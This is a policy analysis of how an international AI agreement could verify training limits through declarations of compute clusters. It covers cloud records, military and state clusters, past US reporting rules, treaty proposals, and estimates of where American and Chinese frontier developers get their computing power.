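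Visits are better, but inspectors can still be deceived. Avellar and Grunewald describe the 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already left. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Inspectors can guard against this by checking identities in advance and testing whether the machines run. But a government that wanted to mislead foreign inspectors would have far greater means and could issue the identity papers itself.

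Even honest logs from every known in-house cluster would not reveal hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues distinguish between accounting for all the work done in known data centers and making sure that nobody has a hidden one. A wider definition of "provider" helps only with the first task, because an operator that hides its cluster will not submit records for it.

Verification based on cloud records would be weakest for government clusters. A military laboratory that kept such records would work for the state whose compliance they were supposed to prove, and that state would first have to admit that the cluster existed.

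## The proposal to declare every large cluster, whoever owns it

Each party to an agreement would give the others a list of every AI cluster above a certain size, whether Amazon rents it out, Meta trains on it or an army runs it in secret. The list would therefore include clusters that have no customers, which cloud records miss. The list would not show what the chips were doing, but each government would know which clusters it had to watch.

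### From opening inventory to regular updates

The parties would first have to agree on a size threshold. They would probably express it in H100-equivalents, because chips differ widely in speed. For example, 40,000 chips that each run at half the speed of an H100 count as 20,000 H100-equivalents. The parties would also need a rule about networking, or an owner could split one big cluster into several small ones on paper and report none of them.

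Each government would then have a fixed period to find its clusters and file an opening inventory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would allow 120 days for this and require an updated register at least every 90 days. A state would have to announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for the treaty's technical body to approve it. Broken chips would count as working until that body had certified their destruction. Otherwise a government could report working chips as broken and install them elsewhere.

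The MIRI draft asks for more detail about the hardware than President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required reports on large American clusters:

| Information | Why the other party would want it | MIRI draft's register | 2023 US order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Inspectors need to know where to go | Yes | Yes |
| Owner | Someone has to answer questions about the chips | Not listed | Known, because the owner reports |
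| Chip types and numbers | They determine the cluster's computing capacity | Yes, with serial numbers where available | Total computing power only |
| Networking | It shows whether the chips can work together on one training run | Yes | Only as a test of which clusters count |
| Power supply | It gives a rough check on the number of chips | Not listed | Not listed |
| Purpose | A limit on training makes training clusters the main concern | Not listed, though operators may have to declare their workloads separately | Not listed |

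It would also be useful for declarations to include power use. With cooling and other equipment, 10,000 H100s need very roughly 15 megawatts, so there would be reason to question a site that declared that many chips but drew 50 megawatts. A statement of the cluster's purpose would be less useful, because an operator can switch from answering users' questions to training a new model by changing the software, without any delivery of chips that would reveal the change.

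### Who would file

States would exchange the declarations, but most of the information would have to come from the owners. Google, for example, would report its clusters to an American authority, probably the Department of Commerce, which would combine them with everyone else's and send the list to the other states. For rented compute, it makes sense for the owner of the chips to report, rather than the customer or the landlord of the building, because otherwise the same chips could be listed two or three times. The cloud company's records would still help, because they could show which customers used a declared cluster.

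A state-owned cloud could declare its clusters just as a private one would, though a rival would have the same doubts about the entry as about the cloud's customer records. The defence ministry would probably have to supply the details of a military cluster, since a civilian regulator seldom has the power to search a base or demand classified files. The state could put these entries in a confidential annex.

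When a company runs a cluster abroad, two governments can have authority over it. In a treaty with many members, both Spain and the United States could declare an American company's data center in Spain, and the other parties could compare the two entries. But in an agreement between only the United States and China, Spain would declare nothing. The United States and China would each have to declare the clusters their companies run in other countries, or developers could keep clusters off the list by building them there.

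### How low to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on the training limit. A cluster that would need decades to break the limit can safely stay off the list, while one that could do it in a month can't. H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would take about this long:

| Size of cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 5 years | 500 years |
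| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 29 days |

The MIRI draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and sets its threshold for declarations at 16 H100-equivalents. It estimates that a cluster of that size would take two years to reach the training limit, assuming a faster number format and better use of the chips. Without those assumptions, it would take five. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would have to report. But many universities and small companies might, because three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would be enough to require a declaration.

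If each training run had to fit in a single cluster, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP could allow a threshold of several thousand chips. But developers are getting better at spreading one run over several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that groups of around 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large run, and that a treaty might therefore have to cover even relatively small data centers. A lower threshold would make this evasion harder, but both governments would have to find many more owners.

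### The American reporting duty

The United States has tried a domestic version of the declaration. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which the Federal Register (2023) printed in full, told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Until the secretary set other technical conditions, the duty applied to a cluster that met all of these:

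- its machines stood together in a single data center;
- a network of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them;
- it had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The threshold is equivalent to roughly 100,000 H100s in the usual 16-bit format. The order did not specify a format, and at the 8-bit speed about 50,000 H100s would reach the threshold. Either figure is far too high for a treaty with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, since a cluster just below 100,000 H100s could exceed that limit in about a month without appearing on the list.

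In January 2024 the department sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, the most capable models. That September it proposed to replace the survey with regular reports. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but raised the network speed to 300 gigabits per second. It also dropped the requirement that all the machines be in one data center. Machines in neighbouring buildings could then have counted as one cluster if the connection between them was fast enough.

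Owners would have had to notify the department every quarter of any such cluster they had or planned to acquire within six months. The department would have replied with questions, which the owner would have had 30 days to answer. An owner with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. The department promised to keep the answers confidential. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters, and that all the new reporting would take about 5,000 hours a year.

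The draft rule left a gap for treaty verification because it did not require the department to ask what types of chips a cluster contained or what they were doing. The required questions were almost entirely about AI models: how companies trained them, who held the finished parameters and how the models did in safety tests. The rule was designed for purposes other than reassuring China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the department that wrote it, presented the information as vital for making sure that AI was safe, reliable and able to withstand cyberattacks. The rule's legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information about the industries that supply the armed forces.

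Neither text dealt with government clusters. The proposed rule covered American citizens, residents and any entity organised under American law, including its foreign branches, and it counted universities and research centers as companies. It did not mention federal agencies or the military, and its wording leaves unclear whether a contractor running a government laboratory would have had to report. The omission mattered little domestically, because the US government can ask its own agencies what they own. But a treaty that copied the wording would leave out the clusters that a rival would most want to know about.

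President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. The AGORA database entry, based on a copy made two months earlier, lists the rule as a proposal, and no final version seems to have followed. The United States has therefore tried a one-time survey of AI developers, but never a standing register of clusters.

### Three designs for an international agreement

Several groups have since proposed agreements under which rival governments, rather than one national regulator, would receive this kind of information. The MIRI draft is the strictest on training. Its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need written approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed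 before the treaty.

The draft also requires states to gather their chips in places that inspectors can watch. Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Inspectors should be able to reach every declared cluster from an international airport within about 12 hours. As an alternative to declaring everything within 120 days, the draft suggests that states declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This would suit inspectors still building up their staff, but it would also give a state more time to hide smaller clusters.

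In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. The forecasting group calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to it, explains the design in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), though he speaks only for himself. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through sales records and move almost all of those to licensed data centers, or "whitesites". Each government could send auditors to the other's whitesites. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would keep training models there, below a capability ceiling that both countries would raise at the same time.

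According to Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview about the plan, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked the results. They report that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centers that states could declare, and that monitoring equipment might add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new center. Alexander says neither side would have to trust the other. Friedman disputes this in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that each government would still have to trust the other's initial declaration, as well as the inspectors and their equipment. He has a point about the declaration, since auditors at a whitesite can watch only the chips there.

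In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues compare several kinds of agreement to see which ones states could verify even under unfavourable conditions. They assume that developers will learn to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency, so the rules would have to reach small data centers as well as large ones. They also assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that.

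An inventory of chips would not be enough to verify rules this detailed. Harack and colleagues suggest putting verification hardware in data centers and building another data center that both sides have checked and trust. Computers there could test one state's claims about its AI work without showing the other state the underlying data. They judge that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing, but could do so after about five years of serious effort.

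| Proposal | What it would limit | Which clusters it would cover | What states would declare or show | State and military clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Location, chips, serial numbers and networking | Covered, with less physical access to sensitive sites |
| Plan A | AI capabilities, under a rising ceiling | Almost all AI chips | Where existing chips are and where new ones go | No exemption in Alexander's account |
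| Harack and colleagues | Depends on the agreement | Small data centers as well as large ones | Facts about the computing itself, with the data kept private | Assumed to need coverage, with secrets protected |

All three would remove the special treatment of rented compute. The MIRI draft and Plan A go well beyond a declaration, because they would also restrict where owners may keep their chips. A more modest treaty could require owners to declare their clusters without making them move their chips.

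### Military clusters

Governments might find it easiest to agree on an exemption for the military, and existing AI law offers precedents. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI leaves out national defence. Those laws can still protect the public from harmful uses of AI by companies and civilian agencies. The same exemption would weaken a limit on training much more, because a state could hand a large cluster to its defence ministry and train past the limit there without breaking its duty to report.

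A treaty could limit the damage by capping the exempt computing power. If each country could keep 1,000 H100-equivalents off the list, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on those chips would take about eight years. But the other side would have to take the cap on trust or inspect the sites that the exemption is meant to protect.

Declaring every large cluster avoids this loophole. In Alexander's account of Plan A, all new and existing chips go to sites that both countries can audit, and he mentions no exception for the armed forces. An American general who wanted a large AI cluster would apparently have to keep it where Chinese auditors could visit. The same would apply to the Chinese army, but equal treatment might not persuade either military.

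Some military computers would also exceed a low threshold without training any AI. The MIRI draft counts every supercomputer as a covered cluster, which would include one that simulates nuclear weapons. It requires all covered clusters to be declared, but at sensitive sites the technical body could rely more on automated equipment, allow foreign inspectors less physical access and tighten the security rules for their visits. The body would still have to establish that nobody was using the chips for banned training.

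This is a reasonable compromise, but it partly restores the imbalance that declarations were meant to remove. Each government would have an incentive to label as many clusters as possible sensitive, and the country with more of its computing in military hands would face lighter checks. The draft acknowledges that different procedures for different sites could damage the agreement if states saw them as unfair. The parties could limit the number of sites that qualify, but they would first have to agree on what makes a site sensitive.

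Another option is to keep AI clusters and military bases apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends this, and Harack and colleagues include it among their best practices "when possible". The armed forces could keep their other classified computers on their bases and use large AI clusters at civilian sites over encrypted connections. Inspectors could then count the AI chips without walking past aircraft or weapons. But armed forces may not want to send their most secret data to a building that foreigners can enter.

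American policy has at times moved away from separating commercial data centers from government sites. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Departments of Defense and Energy to lease federal sites to private companies for AI data centers that would each use around a gigawatt of power or more, according to the American Public Power Association. A data center on Pentagon land might do purely commercial work, but a foreign inspector would still need access to that land. If negotiators wanted separation, agreeing on it before companies built there would be much cheaper.

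### Declarations as target lists

In a crisis, a government could also use a register of locations, chips and power supplies to choose which enemy data centers to target with missile strikes, sabotage or hacking. The entries for military clusters might be the most useful.

A rival would learn little new about the largest sites. The MIRI draft points out that they are hard to hide, the press reports on many of them, and intelligence agencies probably know where they are. It also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange the coordinates of their strategic weapons under the 1991 START I treaty. But a complete register would also reveal smaller sites that satellites might miss, and details of chips and networks that can't be seen from above.

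The MIRI draft also makes the objection harder to dismiss, because it treats some of this vulnerability as an advantage. It argues that other states can more easily watch chips in a few known places and disable them if a government persists in breaking the treaty, a threat that is meant to discourage cheating. A state that joined would therefore be accepting that its rivals could shut down much of its AI industry, and it would have to trust them to do so only in response to a real violation. A treaty that required declarations without moving any chips would require less trust, since it would not concentrate a country's computing power further.

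Espionage is a more everyday worry. Friedman doubts that either side could trust the other not to use inspections to gather intelligence, and the conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of its own proposal. The usual reply is managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. At a data center, they might follow a fixed route, count chips and read serial numbers, but have no access to the data on the machines. Under the MIRI draft, both the inspected country and the country that requested a special inspection would have to approve the team, which could pass on only facts relevant to the treaty.

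States could also put less detail in the declaration. MIRI sketches a possible path to its treaty in which, in the early stages, the United States and China would confidentially tell each other the locations and capacities of important data centers once a year, before accepting any binding limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a technical alternative, in which a chip proves roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world. The time each answer takes shows how far the chip can be from that server. A rival could learn the chip's region without getting its address. But this would need new chips or an extra processor beside each old one, and someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

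To help protect a sensitive site from attack, a government could declare only its region and capacity and give inspectors the address shortly before a visit. The delay would give the government a chance to remove chips. That might be acceptable for a site with tens of thousands of chips, which nobody could empty overnight, but the government could move a cluster of 16 H100s in a van.

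## Where American frontier models are trained

The objection to cloud records assumes that American developers train their most capable models on rented chips. At the end of 2025, five leading American developers rented about half of their computing power. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of each developer's capacity in December 2025, counting all the chips the developer could use, whoever owned them.

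| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
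| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Its own group |

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing capacity they use. Together they had 2.93 million H100-equivalents out of a total of 6.13 million, or about 48 percent. Most of the rest belonged to the developer that used it or to that developer's corporate group.

### How Epoch AI made the estimates

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes evidence that differs from company to company. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. To estimate OpenAI's computing power, Epoch AI divided that capacity among Nvidia's chip models according to Nvidia's sales. An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts, including its share of the server and other equipment, while a newer GB200 needs about 2.1 kilowatts and does the work of 2.5 H100s. As a check, Epoch AI also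 made an estimate from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion and typical rental prices, and got the equivalent of 1.64 million H100s.

The figure for Anthropic is less reliable. It is based on a power capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, which comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents by itself, so a total above a million is plausible. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with having about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity.

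Epoch AI estimated that Google DeepMind used just under 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 46 percent of the computing power Google had running, though the true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Google owned roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, of which Epoch AI estimated that 3.4 million were installed and running. Google has said that about half of its AI computing serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind accounted for 35 percent of that half, because the cloud business also sells access to DeepMind's Gemini models, and for 57 percent of the other half.

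Meta's estimate depends on a similar guess, that about half of its running chips served its AI laboratory and the rest were mostly used to select posts and advertisements for users of its social networks. SpaceXAI's number is the firmest of the five, because SpaceX has published chip counts for its two Colossus sites around Memphis. The documentation lists 635,000 for SpaceXAI and the announcement 615,000, but the difference barely affects the total.

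### How firm the 48 percent is

Because the ranges for the individual companies are so wide, the rented share is uncertain too. If the errors are independent, it was probably between a little under 40 percent and a little over 55 percent. Adding medians also introduces a small error. In Epoch AI's model for Meta, for example, the medians for owned and rented chips are 892,000 and 91,000, which add up to 983,000, but the median for the total is 996,000.

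Meta rented those 91,000 under cloud contracts that it began signing in 2025, most of which had hardly started by the end of the year. SpaceXAI, then called xAI, also rented 20,000 H100s from Oracle to train Grok 2 in 2024, before most of its computing moved to Colossus. Counting Meta's rentals and everything SpaceXAI used outside Colossus would raise the rented share only to about 50 percent.

The estimates include chips that answer users' questions, which is a bigger difficulty for a limit on training. OpenAI used half of its capacity, about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, for research and training. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, so 0.6 million is a cautious figure for it. Google's research spending weakly suggests about a million for DeepMind. Epoch AI gives no split for Meta or SpaceXAI. The rented share of the five companies' research and training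 computing would be about 45 percent if Meta and SpaceXAI used half of their capacity for that work, and about 37 percent if they used all of it.

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Cloud records of Anthropic's chip-hours would therefore mostly concern research and training.

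The five-company total also leaves out chips that their owners could switch to training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Meta alone had roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents running outside its AI laboratory. If Meta could connect them all for one training run, the run would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under four days, and no cloud company would have a record of it.

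Figures on who owns the world's chips can make cloud records look more comprehensive than they are. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All but Meta had large cloud businesses. But Google keeps about half of its AI computing for uses other than its cloud business, and Epoch AI notes that Microsoft and Amazon also have laboratories that train large models.

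### Rentals and leases in 2026

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. The deal soon grew, according to a comparison of the two companies' financial filings in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). In June, SpaceX described a deal for about 325,000 chips at $1.25 billion a month. In October, Anthropic said it would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, expected in December.

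Google agreed to rent another 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October, and the start-up Reflection AI signed a smaller deal. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* that by late November SpaceX was making more than half its money from renting computing power to those two companies. The bills should show how many chips Google rents, but SpaceX may not know whether Google's own AI laboratory or its cloud customers are using them.

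These rentals extend cloud records to more American computing, but perhaps not for long. Once the initial terms of Anthropic's two agreements end in January and March 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could then find other customers or use the chips for its own models. If it used them for its own models, hundreds of thousands of chips could again be recorded only in internal logs by the summer of 2027.

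Anthropic has also signed more conventional cloud deals. In August it agreed to pay London-based Nscale roughly $45 billion over six years for about 460 megawatts of capacity in West Virginia, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Inks $45B Cloud Computing Deal With Nscale Ahead of IPO* (2026). OpenAI added Amazon to its suppliers in February. Epoch AI suggested in its May analysis that both developers' computing power would grow about fourfold in 2026, while the world's grew about threefold. If the other three developers only kept pace with the world, OpenAI and Anthropic's share of the five developers' combined computing power would rise from 48 to about 55 percent by the end of the year.

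But their share may no longer be a good measure of rented compute, because Anthropic is taking direct control of some of its hardware. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the reasons the company gave in its October prospectus. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply most of its computing but also compete with it, so they could put their own needs first. They could also "gain insight" into Anthropic's business from the computing it buys, and an inspector would want their records for much the same reason.

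Around the end of September, Anthropic began signing leases for an alternative called Anthropic Direct. Its partners will find the land and power and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment. The rent is $125.2 billion over five years, slightly more than the $120.5 billion it could pay SpaceX through 2029. Anthropic has also agreed to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD chips, which should start running in 2027.

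On paper, Anthropic still rents almost everything. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

An equipment lease produces much less information than a cloud account. Epoch AI describes one in which a company set up for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrows money, buys racks of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. AI XPV Platform has to know how many racks it owns, because they are the lenders' collateral. The rent is presumably the same whether Anthropic trains a model on the chips or leaves them idle, so the company has no reason to record chip-hours. It could confirm how many chips Anthropic declares, but probably not what Anthropic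 reports doing with them.

Data center landlords know even less about the chips. In August, Macquarie (2026) announced a joint venture with Anthropic and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, to build and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic. Funds managed by Macquarie, an Australian group, will own the business together with GIC. Neither owner answers to Washington or Beijing, so they might be useful witnesses, but they might be able to report only how much electricity each building used.

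### Government clusters

In 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was the US Department of Energy's Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, with 27,648 Nvidia chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that by March 2025 xAI's Colossus had over 50 times Summit's performance. Worldwide, the computing power of public-sector clusters has grown 1.8-fold a year and that of private ones 2.7-fold, according to Epoch AI. The private share of the total rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025.

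The Energy Department has built larger machines since Summit. El Capitan, which simulates nuclear weapons at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,000 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 for AI work. SpaceX's two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, some 30 times as many. Even so, El Capitan could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over two months at 40 percent of its peak speed, so a treaty with a limit at that level would have to cover it.

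In October 2025 the department announced plans for a larger system, Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. At about 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days.

The armed forces and intelligence agencies publish much less about their computing. Pilz and colleagues relied on public sources such as company announcements and supercomputer rankings, and estimate that their dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power. They believe its overall distribution is still broadly representative, but such sources would miss secret clusters. The public sector's small share is therefore weak evidence that the military has no large cluster.

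Some of this secret work runs on machines owned by commercial cloud companies. Amazon opened a cloud region for top-secret work in 2014, and Microsoft, Google and Oracle now sell similar services. In November 2025 Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for government customers and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its top-secret, secret and less sensitive government regions. Colossus 1 and 2 together had about 1 gigawatt at the end of March 2026, so government customers could eventually have computing power on the scale of a leading developer's.

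A cloud company with a classified region needs customer records there, if only to bill the agencies. But Amazon could not lawfully show classified records to Chinese inspectors unless the US government authorized their release. Even a list showing only agencies and their chip-hours might reveal when an intelligence service had started a large project.

The Energy Department's laboratories have logs rather than bills, because scheduling software on a shared supercomputer records who ran each job, on how many machines and for how long. The department already publishes the names of many projects that receive time on its open-science machines, and the hours it awards them, so it could probably share more detailed logs from those machines. El Capitan's weapons work takes place on a classified network, and the department would have good reason to keep those logs secret.

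### How much an outside company could confirm

The 48 percent estimate includes cloud companies with a financial stake in their customers. Amazon and Google have stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft has one in OpenAI. If these three investors are excluded, hardly any of Anthropic's computing at the end of 2025 could have been checked against an outside company's records. OpenAI's could have been checked only where it rented from others, such as Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI's entire capacity was 28 percent of the five-company total, so the share rented from providers with no such stake was below 28 percent. That share has probably risen since, because SpaceX now rents computing to Anthropic and, as a competitor, has less reason to lie on Anthropic's behalf.

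The premise that American developers train on rented compute is therefore about half right. Cloud records would cover nearly all of OpenAI's computing and, until Anthropic Direct grows, most of Anthropic's, but they would miss most of what Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use. An agreement that relied on these records would leave the United States, too, with plenty of unmonitored computing capacity.

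## Where Chinese frontier models are trained

The objection to cloud records also depends on Chinese developers training on clusters that they or the state own. Among the leading developers, only DeepSeek clearly does this. Zhipu and MiniMax mostly rent their computing power, while Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent own many chips but also rent from foreign companies.

There is less evidence about Chinese developers than about American ones. Zhipu and MiniMax had to describe their suppliers in the prospectuses for their Hong Kong share sales in early 2026. Outsiders know about the other five mainly from news reports that cite unnamed sources.

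| Developer | Main models | Own chips | Rented in China | Rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | Yes, and it runs a large cloud | None reported | Southeast Asia |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Yes, possibly including a site in Inner Mongolia | None reported | Mainly Malaysia |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Yes, and it runs a large cloud | None reported | From a Japanese company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Yes | None reported | None reported |
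| Moonshot | Kimi | Disputed | About 20,000 chips from Alibaba, which denies part of the story | Southeast Asia |
| Zhipu | GLM | Some hardware bought in 2022 and 2023 | Yes | No foreign cloud among its disclosed suppliers |
| MiniMax | MiniMax | None for training | Yes | From Singaporean companies |

### Start-ups that rent

MiniMax has no training cluster of its own and calls this a "light-asset" strategy, according to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. Its cloud suppliers have included five Chinese companies, two Singaporean ones and one incorporated in both countries. Zhipu's five largest suppliers in 2025 were all Chinese cloud companies.

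A blog post, Nuefunnel's *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*, calculates from Zhipu's prospectus that computing rose from 17 percent of the company's research and development costs in 2022 to 72 percent in the first half of 2025. Much of the computing Zhipu rents must therefore go to training and experiments. Zhipu also needs outside providers to serve its users. CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026) reports that the company sought more of them within days of releasing its GLM-5 model in February.

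Another company therefore knows how many chips each start-up used and for how long. That company may not be neutral, since Tencent has invested in Zhipu, and subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba have invested in MiniMax. MiniMax's prospectus identifies its suppliers only by letter, so it is unclear whether its investors also rent chips to it, as Amazon and Google do to Anthropic.

Moonshot is the most disputed case, and perhaps the most important. The Next Web describes its Kimi K3 as the largest model whose parameters anyone can download, and says it matched Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on several measures. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot could use about 20,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) and newer Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. Alibaba had reportedly supplied the Hoppers, but it told Reuters that the claim about H200s was "completely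 groundless". Reuters could not confirm the original report.

If the Hoppers are as fast as H100s, 20,000 of them would need almost five months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP at 40 percent of peak speed, so a developer that wanted to finish sooner would want the Blackwells too. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reports that, according to the US government, Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and also rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models. The purchase would break US export law, while the rental would generally be legal and leave a cloud record.

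Even when chips are rented, their owner's records may not show which developer used them. The Next Web notes that Chinese cloud companies have sometimes obtained restricted chips from foreign owners overseas and leased that capacity to customers in China. The foreign owner's records would then name the Chinese cloud company, and only that company would know which developer had used the chips.

### Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek

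Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest models in data centers across Southeast Asia in 2025, according to two people with direct knowledge who spoke to the Financial Times. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), the Financial Times article as republished in The Irish Times, says the usual arrangement is to lease a data center that a non-Chinese company owns and operates. Training abroad increased after April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

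According to the same article, Chinese companies may not send private data out of the country, so when they customise a model with a Chinese client's data, they must do that training in China.

The three big companies also have large stocks of their own chips. TechIntelPro, citing research by the consultancy Omdia, reports that Chinese firms bought more than a million H20s in 2024. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent kept most of theirs for internal projects, such as training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, instead of renting them out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the H20's arithmetic speed at about 15 percent of the H200's, so a million H20s would equal about 150,000 H100s. H20s are better at answering users' questions than at training, but a company with enough of them could still train a large model without leaving a record at any outside provider.

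ByteDance may also use a campus in Inner Mongolia that the data center company VNET is building. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates from satellite images that the site has 123,000 H100-equivalents, probably Huawei chips. In theory, they could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three weeks. VNET has said that the campus handles work related to training, but Epoch AI calls ByteDance's role as owner and user of the chips "speculative". If ByteDance owns the chips, VNET only rents it space and has no chip-hours to report.

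DeepSeek comes closest to what the objection describes. People familiar with the company told the Financial Times that it trained in China and had built a large cluster of Nvidia chips before the American export bans. Huawei had stationed engineers at DeepSeek's headquarters in Hangzhou to help develop the next generation of Chinese AI chips. The report dates from November 2025, and DeepSeek may also have rented chips since then. Its V3 model took only about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it would have fallen below a treaty limit of 10²⁶ FLOP anyway.

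### Rentals that American records could reach

Only about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, so Chinese developers have good reason to look abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that they could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents remotely (with a plausible range of 600,000 to 1.8 million), out of 2.8 million in all. The estimate comes from a simulation that combines reported projects, such as clusters in Southeast Asia, with an allowance for undiscovered ones. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would say.

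*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower number is based on press reports of particular rentals. For the upper number, King started with the about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and subtracted those that were not for rent or that American AI developers were using. Chinese companies could have rented the remaining 9 million if nobody else had wanted them. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower one.

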